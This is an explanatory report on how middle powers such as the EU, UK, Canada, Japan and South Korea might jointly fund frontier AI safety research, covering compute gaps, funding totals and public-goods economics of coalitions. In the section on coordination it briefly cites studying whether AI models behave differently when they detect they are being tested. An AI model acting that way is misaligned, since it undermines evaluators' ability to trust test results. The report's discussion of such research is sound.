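# Joint funding of frontier AI safety research by middle powers

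## What joint funding means and which countries would take part

Middle powers jointly fund AI safety research when several governments outside the United States and China pay together for work to make the most capable AI systems reliable, safe and secure. One such fund has existed since July 2025, but most writing on the subject concerns larger schemes that nobody has built yet. The proposals usually start from the fact that companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of the strongest models, while people everywhere use them and would suffer from their failures.

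*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model may stop counting as frontier AI within months as more capable ones are released. The term excludes specialised systems, such as programs that only predict the weather, however well they perform.

*Safety research* is research on making AI systems reliable, safe and secure. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes it as work to reduce the risks of misuse by people and of accidents that stem from a system's own properties, such as a dangerous capability or a tendency to behave unreliably. The paper includes studying and measuring those properties, finding training methods that curb risky behaviour, and working out how to release a system safely. One main branch is alignment, which aims to make a system act as its developers and users intend. Another is evaluation,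 which measures what a model can do and how it behaves, and a third is interpretability, which examines the computations inside it. Other groups work on protection against misuse, for instance on safeguards that stop a model from helping someone plan a cyberattack.

Governments do much of their work in this field through *AI safety institutes*, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Some, including the British one, now use "security" in their names.

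### Which countries count as middle powers

Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) gives the broadest definition of a middle power, as any internationally influential country other than the United States or China, which would include Russia and Saudi Arabia. Writers on AI usually use the term more narrowly, for a country or bloc that has real AI talent, money or industry but cannot match the United States or China on its own. Some of them prefer "bridge power", the term used in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

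Even sources that use the narrower meaning list different countries. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a private funder's call for proposals, mentions the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, as well as blocs like the EU, but says the foundation has no fixed list. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) focuses on Europe, Japan and South Korea. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, advises Europe to seek out the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India.

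The lists differ because they serve different purposes. Astralis is looking for countries that can influence how AI develops, whether through chip supply chains, diplomacy or capable civil services. It includes Singapore partly because Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on safety research priorities. Brookings wants a coalition for industrial AI and robotics, so its list favours manufacturing economies. The Centre for Future Generations is choosing partners for the EU, so its list excludes the EU itself.

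A safety research fund needs researchers, money, and public officials who can tell a good proposal from a weak one. A strong robotics industry would help much less. By those criteria, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea look like the natural core members. They recur across the lists, and all five already take part in the international network of AI safety institutes. The case for adding India, Australia, Switzerland or Singapore depends more on what the fund would study.

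### The gap in computing power

*Compute*, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, is the plainest measure of how far ahead the United States and China are. The most familiar figures come from the Oxford blueprint, in which Abecassis and colleagues gave the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Their chart measures compute in H100-equivalents, each matching one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. It shows 1,079,000 for the United States and 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined, a ratio of nearly fourteen to one.

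These numbers come from an incomplete dataset compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. The paper behind it, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the dataset covered only 10–20% of global AI supercomputer performance, although the researchers believed that the distribution among countries was broadly representative. Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute that publishes the annual AI Index, estimated world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, about twelve times the total in the blueprint's chart. Capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which explains some of that difference but probably not most of it.

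Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (27 October 2026) gives a newer estimate, which starts from customs records. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese figure is less certain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including many that nobody has proposed as members of a research fund. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe alone will have around 5% in 2031, which means that planned European data centres would at most maintain the share described in the blueprint.

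A country's data centres may belong to foreign companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, counting their data centres in all countries. Brookings expects the same five to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Production of finished models is similarly concentrated, with South Korea a partial exception. Its science ministry, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, counted 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

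This gap matters more for some kinds of safety research than for others. A group that tests a finished model usually needs far fewer chips than the company that trained it, so the gap is a bigger problem for a plan to build models than for a plan to give grants, though it affects both. The essay *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the blueprint on the OECD's AI site, describes a second gap within countries, where university researchers often lack the computing resources that company laboratories use routinely. A grant that pays only salaries would leave them without those resources.

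### Coordination, pooled funds and joint laboratories

Calls for middle powers to "cooperate" or "pool resources" cover arrangements with very different costs. Suppose several governments want to know whether AI models behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them. With *coordination*, their institutes would agree on how to run and report such tests, each on its own budget. With a *pooled fund*, the governments would pay into one budget, invite proposals and award a grant to the best team. With a *joint laboratory*, they would found and own an institution together and hire staff to build or train the models needed to study the question.

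The network of AI safety institutes is almost purely a means of coordination. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France and the EU are both members, which is one reason counts of "participating countries" in this field seldom agree. The members are public bodies whose mandates vary. When the network was taking shape, the Centre for Future Generations observed that each country was largely free to interpret what its institute should do.

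The network's members share evaluation methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, describes a 2026 meeting in Seoul that coincided with the network's first guidance document. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark that suits a test's purpose, which settings and scoring rules to hold constant so that two laboratories can compare results, how to draw out a model's full ability before concluding that it cannot do something, and what to log. Individual institutes have also written papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than the model alone. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or compute to begin by asking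 what decision their results would inform.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name, which drops the word "safety", as a sharper focus on the science of measurement. That field is narrower than safety research as a whole, which also includes work on removing the dangerous tendencies that measurement finds in models.

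Neither the British announcement nor AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions a common research budget, and the network's published work does not need one. Experts on national payrolls can meet, compare notes and write guidance, but that arrangement does not let them commission three years of work from a university team in another member country. Turning the network into a fund would also raise an awkward question about membership, because the United States belongs to it and is not a middle power.

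A pooled fund adds a budget and a single procedure for spending it, both of which the network lacks, and lets researchers stay where they already work. The Alignment Project, which several governments back, is the first example. Members of such a fund have to agree on which proposals deserve money, but unlike the owners of a joint laboratory, they do not have to agree on where to put a building, whom to appoint as director or who may use a powerful model.

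The comparison with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has blurred this last distinction because it has been applied to different kinds of institution. Ho and colleagues likened their proposed AI Safety Project to CERN. The project's researchers would get access to advanced models for safety work, while a separate institution would build frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations recommends a "CERN for AI", by which it means a jointly governed institution with enough compute to train its own models and with safety research as one of several tasks. The blueprint also cites CERN, alongside the aircraft maker Airbus, as a precedent for a partnership that would produce competitive models.

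### From an idea in 2023 to the proposals of 2026

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, first described the AI Safety Project as one of four possible international institutions for AI. Governments took up the least expensive part of the agenda first. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a group of them stated their intention to cooperate on safety science, and on 21 November 2024 their institutes met in San Francisco and launched the network (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The Alignment Project followed in July 2025. The Oxford blueprint, a much more ambitious plan for a shared frontier AI programme, appeared that November.

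Middle powers became a popular subject in 2026, at first for reasons outside AI. In January Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at Davos of a rupture in the international order and called on middle powers to coordinate more closely, as University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* recounts. In February Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argued for national "sovereign AI" strategies. In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as partners, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June the American government temporarily cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which made dependence on the United States a practical concern.

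The proposals that followed mostly concern access and bargaining power. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argued for small partnerships built on complementary strengths. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, treated jointly building models and hardware as one option among several, and judged that control over an indispensable part of the AI supply chain would be useful in almost every future they considered. Research funding comes up less often. A July white paper by the Paris Peace Forum (2026) and the French safety centre CeSIA calls trusted evidence on AI-enabled cyber risk "a public good worth funding together", but it covers only the area where AI security meets cybersecurity. The Astralis Foundation offered around $10 million in the autumn, but this is private money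 for work on what middle powers should do.

Leaders have meanwhile signed joint statements. In September, 21 countries and the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories want mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and perhaps a new international body to set standards and check compliance. A smaller group issued a more technically detailed declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as its first government signatories, alongside ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating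 frontier models and a public repository for test methods and results, and they gave the institute network a role in making those results comparable.

The six governments do not closely match the analysts' lists. Bahrain and Norway are not named on any of the three. The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, which would be desirable members of any sizeable research fund, were not among the first to sign the declaration but can still do so.

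## How much is spent on AI safety research and who pays for it

One common argument for a joint fund is that safety research has never had enough money, which is hard to dispute for most of the field's history. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a British charity, put total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Donors now give far more, but companies also spend far more on AI, and people who compare the two totals often count different things.

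### The one-to-400 ratio

In their July 2026 white paper, the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA wrote that philanthropists put roughly one dollar into AI safety and security research for every $400 spent on advancing AI capabilities. In a note, they cite annual figures of about $200 million from philanthropy and "hundreds of billions of dollars" of investment. These figures do not match the ratio, because 400 times $200 million is only $80 billion. Even $200 billion of investment, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean, would make the ratio one to 1,000.

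The note cites Stanford for investment, and several totals in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* would fit. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide. Acquisitions, minority stakes and share offerings bring the world total to $581.7 billion.

The $200 million figure is also out of date. Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, alone committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and setting up organisations), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million more, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million, 86% of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.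 Counting only the AI share of that last amount, the three add up to about $440 million for 2025. This total leaves out smaller donors and may count some grants twice, since several of these funders pay into each other's projects.

Five of the largest technology companies plan capital spending of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This includes $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in the same year.

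| Money going into AI | Amount | Dollars per philanthropic dollar, if donors give $200 million | Dollars per philanthropic dollar, using the same year's donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total that a ratio of 400 would require | $80 billion | 400 | – |
| US private investment, 2025 | $286 billion | 1,430 | 650 |
| World private investment, 2025 | $345 billion | 1,720 | 780 |
| World corporate investment, 2025 | $582 billion | 2,910 | 1,320 |
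| Capital spending of five US companies, 2026 | up to $828 billion | 4,140 | at most 830 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, and every ratio in it is lower than one to 400. The trend is less clear. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving, the main donor, doubled its commitments from $168 million, but American private investment in AI grew 2.6-fold, so the gap widened. The much larger commitments of 2026 may narrow it.

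### What the ratios leave out

None of the investment totals measures spending on AI capabilities research. Stanford HAI's private investment figure counts money raised in financing rounds, which companies may take years to spend. It includes firms that sell products built on other companies' models, such as Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding assistant, which raised $2.3 billion in November 2025. It excludes what Google, Microsoft and Meta spend from their own revenue, as well as Chinese state funding of AI firms, estimated at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. About $214 billion of the $582 billion corporate total went to mergers and acquisitions, which mostly change who owns an existing company.

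Capital spending is also an imperfect measure, because it pays for buildings and chips, many of which will run finished models for customers. The totals are company-wide, so they presumably include Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's launch sites. They also exclude the salaries of the researchers who design new models.

The largest omission on the safety side is the companies' own safety work. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a grant programme at the OpenAI Foundation, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI companies are investing substantially in model safety, but he gives no figure. The sum could easily exceed everything philanthropists give to AI safety. If safety teams and their computing took up 0.5% of that $828 billion, they would cost about $4 billion a year.

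Publications give a rough idea of how much of this work companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 255 (20%) concerned safety and reliability. Among academic papers, the figure was 438 of 3,140 (14%). The corporate safety papers clustered in alignment and testing, and few covered risks that appear after a model's release. The 20% figure probably overstates the share of companies' research budgets that goes to safety, because a company gains goodwill by publishing safety work but may lose an advantage by publishing a better training method.

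The ratios are therefore a poor guide to how much safety research takes place. They are a better guide to independent research, done by people who do not work for the companies whose models they study, which is the kind a fund run by governments would mainly support. However, they omit what governments already pay for independent research.

### Public money, country by country

Governments can pay their own staff to test models, or they can give grants to outside researchers. A pooled fund would give grants, so a country's existing grants are a better sign of what it could contribute than the size of its testing institute. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA reviewed several governments and found far more testing than grant-making, though they focused on cybersecurity and may have missed grants with other labels.

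The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models alongside the National Cyber Security Centre and runs several grant schemes, some of them open to researchers abroad. UK AISI put the total for the largest scheme, the Alignment Project, at £27 million when it announced the first 60 awards. Part of that money comes from companies, charities and other governments.

Canada also does both, with less money. Its natural sciences research council and its signals-intelligence agency jointly fund unclassified research that the researchers may publish, in multi-year projects worth several million dollars each. Its national AI safety institute, launched in 2024, has a research programme of about 27 million Canadian dollars. The British and Canadian programmes together come to well under $100 million over several years, while Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

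Japan and Germany have focused on testing. Japan's AI safety institute evaluates models and organises *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It opened these exercises to Japanese security companies in January 2026, but it commissions no outside research. Germany's research ministry first invited proposals in this area in 2024, with a focus on practical security tools. In 2026 Germany's National Security Council agreed to set up an AI security institute that draws on two existing agencies. That institute also did not fund outside research when the white paper appeared.

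INESIA, France's AI safety institute, dates from January 2025 and brings together the national cybersecurity authority with bodies that specialise in AI and in measurement. Its 2026 roadmap commits it to work on methods for evaluating and certifying AI systems, but as of July the government had not specified how it would give grants to others. The European Commission announced its own testing capacity and research support under Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. By July it had not made clear whether that money would go to independent researchers or to regulatory testing and deploying tools.

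The review does not cover South Korea or Australia, but both have institutes in the international network and so pay for some testing. Australia's foreign ministry also contributes to the Common Good Cyber Fund, along with an American charity and the foreign ministries of the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada and the Netherlands. The fund supports non-profits that defend the public against cyberattacks, and expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026. It is small and has a different purpose, but some of these governments already pay into a common budget with a private donor through it.

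Large headline figures can be misleading. Italy's 2025 AI law set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, far more than any grant programme above, but the money goes to companies as venture capital and funds no open research.

Local industry cannot easily fill the funding gap. According to Stanford HAI, private AI investment in 2025 came to $5.9 billion in the United Kingdom, $4.4 billion in France, $4.3 billion in Canada, $3.9 billion in Germany, $2.5 billion in Australia, $1.8 billion in South Korea and $1.1 billion in Japan. The total, about $24 billion, was a twelfth of the American figure. Countries with few rich AI companies also have few donors whose wealth comes from AI.

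### The philanthropic funders

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 80% of the $440 million counted above. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its recent commitments include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Because grants like these run for several years, its grantees will spend less in 2026 than the $1 billion it expects to commit that year.

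Published totals for Longview differ. The bulletin gives $266 million directed to reducing AI risk since 2018, and the Paris Peace Forum gives "over" $204 million up to June 2026. Most of this money comes from other donors, whom Longview advises on how to spend it. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has a five-year, $125 million programme called AI2050, but it covers beneficial AI in a broad sense, so it should not all be counted as safety funding. The foundation's programme for the science of AI safety began with $10 million. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) promised $100 million through 2031, but that should not all be counted either, since it also covers biotechnology and quantum computing.

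The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become one of the largest donors. Zaremba reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. Direct contributions from the developers have been much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropic partners, and the companies and partners together initially committed a little over $10 million.

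Nearly all of this money is American or British. The Paris Peace Forum found that no foundation in continental Europe or Japan funds technical safety research at scale. One partial exception is Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, according to the bulletin, though some of that will go to animal welfare and other causes. For a researcher in Tokyo or Berlin, the realistic options are often general university funding or applying to a foundation in another country.

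A grant in July 2026 showed how far private money had moved ahead of public money. Coefficient Giving granted $160 million for alignment research to Resolution, a non-profit established only the month before, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* sets out a base of $108 million, part of which is for grants to other groups. The other $52 million depends on whether Resolution hires enough people and how much computing it needs. Resolution plans to have teams of mathematicians and experimenters use AI systems to speed up theoretical work, with small and medium experiments but no large training runs.

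The guaranteed $108 million alone is about three times the Alignment Project's whole budget. The two sides agreed on it within six weeks of first speaking. Resolution says it will pay well above academic and non-profit norms, although it will not match the shares that frontier companies offer. A joint fund of middle powers would compete for some of the same people.

### Dependence on a few donors

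The field has already lost one major donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. FTX had financed a research fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. The fund ended with the collapse, and its grantees suddenly lost their support. The Paris Peace Forum points out that no other donor was ready to take over their funding.

Funding is no less concentrated today. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several backers of the research non-profit, and the principal ones include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which fund organisations across the field. Nothing suggests that any of them is as fragile as FTX was, but a founder's change of mind would be enough to cause similar damage, especially to an organisation like Resolution that started with a single funder.

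New money might spread the risk, or it might replace one dependency with another. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026) observes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' stock market value. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly over fears about AI spending. A longer fall would shrink the wealth of several new donors at the same time.

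It is also unclear how quickly the field could use such sums. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models a scenario in which annual giving to AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, while organisations can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of it. By 2032, about $20 billion would be unspent. The model rests on guesses about valuations and donors' choices, and part of it is already out of date. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the model has all donors giving in 2027, though some of the difference arises because the model uses a stricter definition of safety. Even if the model's figures are wrong, funding can grow faster than the number of people able to spend it well.

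Public money would be useful even if total spending on AI safety research were already large enough, because it would add a second kind of funder. Governments do cut research budgets, but rarely in response to a fall in an AI company's share price.

### Safety's share of research, and the one-third target

Safety research looks far less marginal when measured by papers than by spending. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (nearly 1,300). The paper defined safety fairly narrowly, including alignment, interpretability and the security of highly capable systems but excluding the reliability of ordinary specialised models.

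Estimates vary with the definition and sample used. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that safety made up 2% of all AI research, as Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024. ETO's count includes much more research than Silva's. According to ETO's *AI safety*, American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies a total of about 56,000. Chinese organisations contributed to 12% and German ones to 5%.

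Germany has hardly any dedicated safety grants, so ordinary university budgets and general research grants probably paid for much of the work behind its 2,588 articles, which were counted under a broad definition of safety research. Ratios of philanthropic dollars to investment leave out this money, and other countries with strong universities presumably fund some safety research in the same way. It is unclear how much of this work concerns frontier AI.

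Safety's 6.4% share of conference papers is some 40 times larger than its share of AI spending, which is one dollar in 650. The two figures are compatible because writing papers mostly takes researchers' time, while most of the money going into AI buys chips and data centres. Counting papers is therefore the better way to gauge how many researchers work on safety, but spending is a better measure of who can afford experiments on large models.

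The best-known target for safety spending comes from a 2024 article in *Science*, in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. It would not make sense to apply this target to the $828 billion figure for data centre construction. Under the target, a government that spent €300 million a year on AI research would spend at least €100 million of it on safety and ethical use, more than the entire British and Canadian grant programmes described above.

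The fraction expresses a priority and isn't based on an estimate of what the necessary research would cost. A ministry could also get much of the way to a third by relabelling work on the reliability of medical software or on discrimination in hiring tools. Silva would welcome some of that, since she objects that the narrow definition neglects harm people already suffer. Among the safety papers, 11% mention direct harm to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. But a government that met the target this way might add nothing to research on frontier AI. A budget line with a stated purpose would be easier to check than a percentage.

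### Whether the fault lies in the amount or the allocation

The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA argue that the main constraint is an "architecture of allocation", by which they mean that funders built their programmes inside separate fields, so good work between those fields doesn't fit any programme. They did not use their ratio to ask for more money. They consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. Researchers who study how criminals might use AI for hacking said that funding calls suited either AI development or cybersecurity operations, and that reviewers understood only half of a proposal. Some projects were too applied for a research funder and too immature for anyone who pays for finished tools. Applicants said they changed their plans to fit the available funding.

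Coefficient Giving says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, another donor with the same contacts and reviewers would add less than the amount of money suggests. The white paper also cites research on earlier science programmes, in which funding for a chosen theme tended to strengthen existing networks and did little to widen the range of questions studied.

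Still, the paper overstates the contrast. Its evidence comes from one part of the field and from people with direct experience of rejected proposals. Of the five practical obstacles it lists, at least two are largely due to a lack of money. Researchers lack the computing power to test models under realistic conditions, and people who understand both AI and security leave for companies that pay more. A better-designed call for proposals would solve neither problem. Two others, the lack of a shared way to describe risks and the lack of tests that different teams can reproduce, do require coordination first. The fifth is access to the strongest models, which developers can withdraw however large the grant.

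For middle powers, the shortage seems to lie more in where the money goes and what it funds than in the world total. An extra $50 million for established groups in California or London would add modestly to what private donors already give. It would matter much more in Germany or Japan, where public institutes test models but do not fund outsiders, or if it bought computing time for university teams that have none.

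## Why safety research may attract too little money

Most middle-power governments test AI models but pay for little outside research on making them safer. Economists would expect something like this, because a research finding is often a *public good*, which others can use without paying and without using it up. If a team in Munich publishes a reliable way to find hidden flaws in a model, a bank in Tokyo can apply it as freely as a bank in Frankfurt. Japan benefits whether or not it contributed, so it has a reason to let Germany pay.

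*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) points out that only part of the field fits the description of a public good. Computing power and skilled researchers do not, since a chip or a person busy on one project is unavailable to another. The knowledge they produce fits much better. Patents or secrecy can restrict access to it for a while, but AI researchers have long posted their papers and code online.

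A fund could keep its results for members. That would make them a *club good*, like a satellite network that only subscribers can use, and outsiders would have to pay to benefit. But a safety method that the leading American and Chinese developers cannot use would protect nobody from their models' failures. Ho and colleagues suggest publishing safety findings while letting member states own or cheaply license other inventions with commercial value.

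### How much a group should spend

A public good benefits every member of a group at once, so the members should compare its price with their combined benefit, whereas the buyer of a private good considers only their own. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that the group should keep spending until the members' marginal benefits (what one more million is worth to each of them) add up to the marginal cost (the million itself).

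The following example is invented, and all amounts are in millions of euros. Five members each value total spending on safety research, G, at B × ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm and B is larger for members with more to gain. B is 100 for the EU, 21 for Japan, 19 for the United Kingdom, 11 for Canada and 9 for South Korea. Companies, charities and other governments already spend 60. One more million is worth B/G to a member, so each additional million is worth less than the one before.

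A government acting alone adds money only while its own B/G is above 1. The EU therefore pays 40, which brings the total to 100. At that point another million is worth 0.21 million to Japan and 0.11 million to Canada, so none of the other four pays anything. The five values of B sum to 160, so if the five act together, they should spend until the total reaches 160, which means adding 100 instead of 40.

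Suppose that they divide the 100 in proportion to B, which makes Canada's share 6.9. If Canada then leaves, the remaining four have a combined B of 149 and cut the total to 149. Canada loses 11 × ln(160/149), or about 0.8, and saves the whole 6.9. Leaving pays, and economists call this *free riding*. The same calculation for each member gives these results:

| Member | B | Share of the 100 | Saves by leaving | Loses by leaving |
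|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 100 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 47.0 |
| Japan | 21 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Canada | 11 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| South Korea | 9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 |

Only the EU does better by staying. If it left, the others would add nothing, and it would go back to paying 40. Charging the small members less would help, but no way of splitting the bill removes the problem in this example. The EU would pay up to 87 before leaving became worthwhile, and the other four would pay less than 7 between them, so the total would be less than 94 of the 100 they need.

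The result depends heavily on how much outsiders spend. If their spending rose from 60 to 100, the EU acting alone would stop paying, and if it rose to 160, even the five together would have no reason to add anything. Private donations to safety research are growing fast, so free riding by governments does not by itself prove that a joint fund is worthwhile. Its supporters also have to show that further research would be worth more to the members than it costs.

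The formula also treats all money as interchangeable, although a government's own spending may bring it benefits that a Californian donor's grants would not, such as trained people at home or research independent of the AI companies. In the example, Canada would remain a member if membership brought it national benefits worth more than about 6.1. This makes demands for a national return easier to understand, even though they complicate the choice of projects.

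### Why small members lean on large ones

The EU's position in the example follows a pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser described in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They modelled countries that act in their own interest and share a benefit such as military defence. They concluded that an alliance will spend less than it should and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share, and they supported both conclusions with data from NATO and the United Nations.

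Smaller allies pay disproportionately little for a shared defence more because they gain less from it than because of bad faith. Zeckhauser later explained in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that a country twice as big gets twice the benefit from each extra unit of defence, other things being equal, so it is still willing to pay after its smaller allies have stopped. The heavy American share of NATO's costs was therefore to be expected, a conclusion that greatly disappointed Olson and Zeckhauser's superiors.

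Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough to supply the good alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to great powers, which might pay for AI safety in their own interest and benefit everyone else. The EU is the obvious candidate among middle powers. It might pay for a lot of research whatever the others did, and the others would know that.

### Which coalitions hold together

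Canada's partners could threaten to close the fund if Canada left. In the example, Canada would have no reason to believe them, because the remaining four are together about 10 better off if they carry on without Canada than if they go back to letting the EU pay alone.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) is built on this problem of empty threats. No world government exists to make a country join a treaty, so the treaty has to enforce itself. To do that, it must threaten a punishment that the other members, as a group, would want to carry out when the time came.

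A hypothetical example shows how this limits membership. Joining costs a country 10, and each member's contribution is worth 3 to every country, whether or not it has joined. With four members, each pays 10 and receives 12. If one left, the other three would each receive only 9 for their 10, so they would stop contributing and the country that left would get nothing. All four therefore stay. With five members, each pays 10 and receives 15, a gain of 5. If one left, the other four would still gain from contributing and would continue. The fifth member therefore leaves, because it then receives 12 without paying, which is more than the 5 it gained as a member.

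If each contribution is worth 6, two members are enough to make the effort worthwhile, and a third would do better outside. If each is worth 0.1, it takes about a hundred countries to break even, so a hundred might keep cooperating, but they would gain almost nothing. Barrett found that the more there is to gain from cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain it in full, and for some problems even three are too many. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett had already reached a pessimistic view of agreements among many countries from two other models.

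The theory is not conclusive for AI. Barrett assumed that countries are identical, which the EU and South Korea are not. He also considered only full cooperation, but a fund that falls short of it might still do much good. Later economists have found conditions under which large coalitions survive even when the gains from cooperation are large. Governments also sometimes pay when a simple model predicts that they won't, as the Alignment Project shows.

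Barrett argues that countries mostly keep the agreements they sign, and that the hard part is giving them a reason to sign. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted members' trade with non-members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty for staying out. Like Kyoto, a research fund that publishes everything would give countries little reason to join. It could reward members with things that are easier to withhold than a published paper, such as computing time, training places or a say over which problems to study.

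### Sums, breakthroughs and weak links

The example so far has assumed that every euro adds to the total benefit from safety research. That is true of some safety research, but Barrett's later work sorts public goods into several categories by how contributions combine. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* argues that different parts of AI safety belong in different categories, and Blomquist and colleagues match three of the categories to particular tasks.

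Testing depends largely on *aggregate effort*. Models behave differently across languages, uses and versions, so a Korean group's tests add to those of a Canadian group. Repeating an experiment also makes the original result more trustworthy. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of jointly developing safety assessment standards. Free riding does the most damage here because every contributor that drops out leaves a gap, yet none seems essential. A pooled fund would directly increase the total testing effort.

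In a *best-shot* problem, a single success is enough for everyone. For example, only one team would need to discover a method for proving mathematically that a system will stay within set limits, or a training technique that makes models resistant to manipulation. Free riding matters less in these cases, provided that some funder thinks the result is worth the cost. Splitting the money among five countries could do harm if it left every team too small to succeed. Pooling helps when no single government can afford a serious attempt. It also helps when nobody can tell which approach will work, since a larger budget can pay for several attempts.

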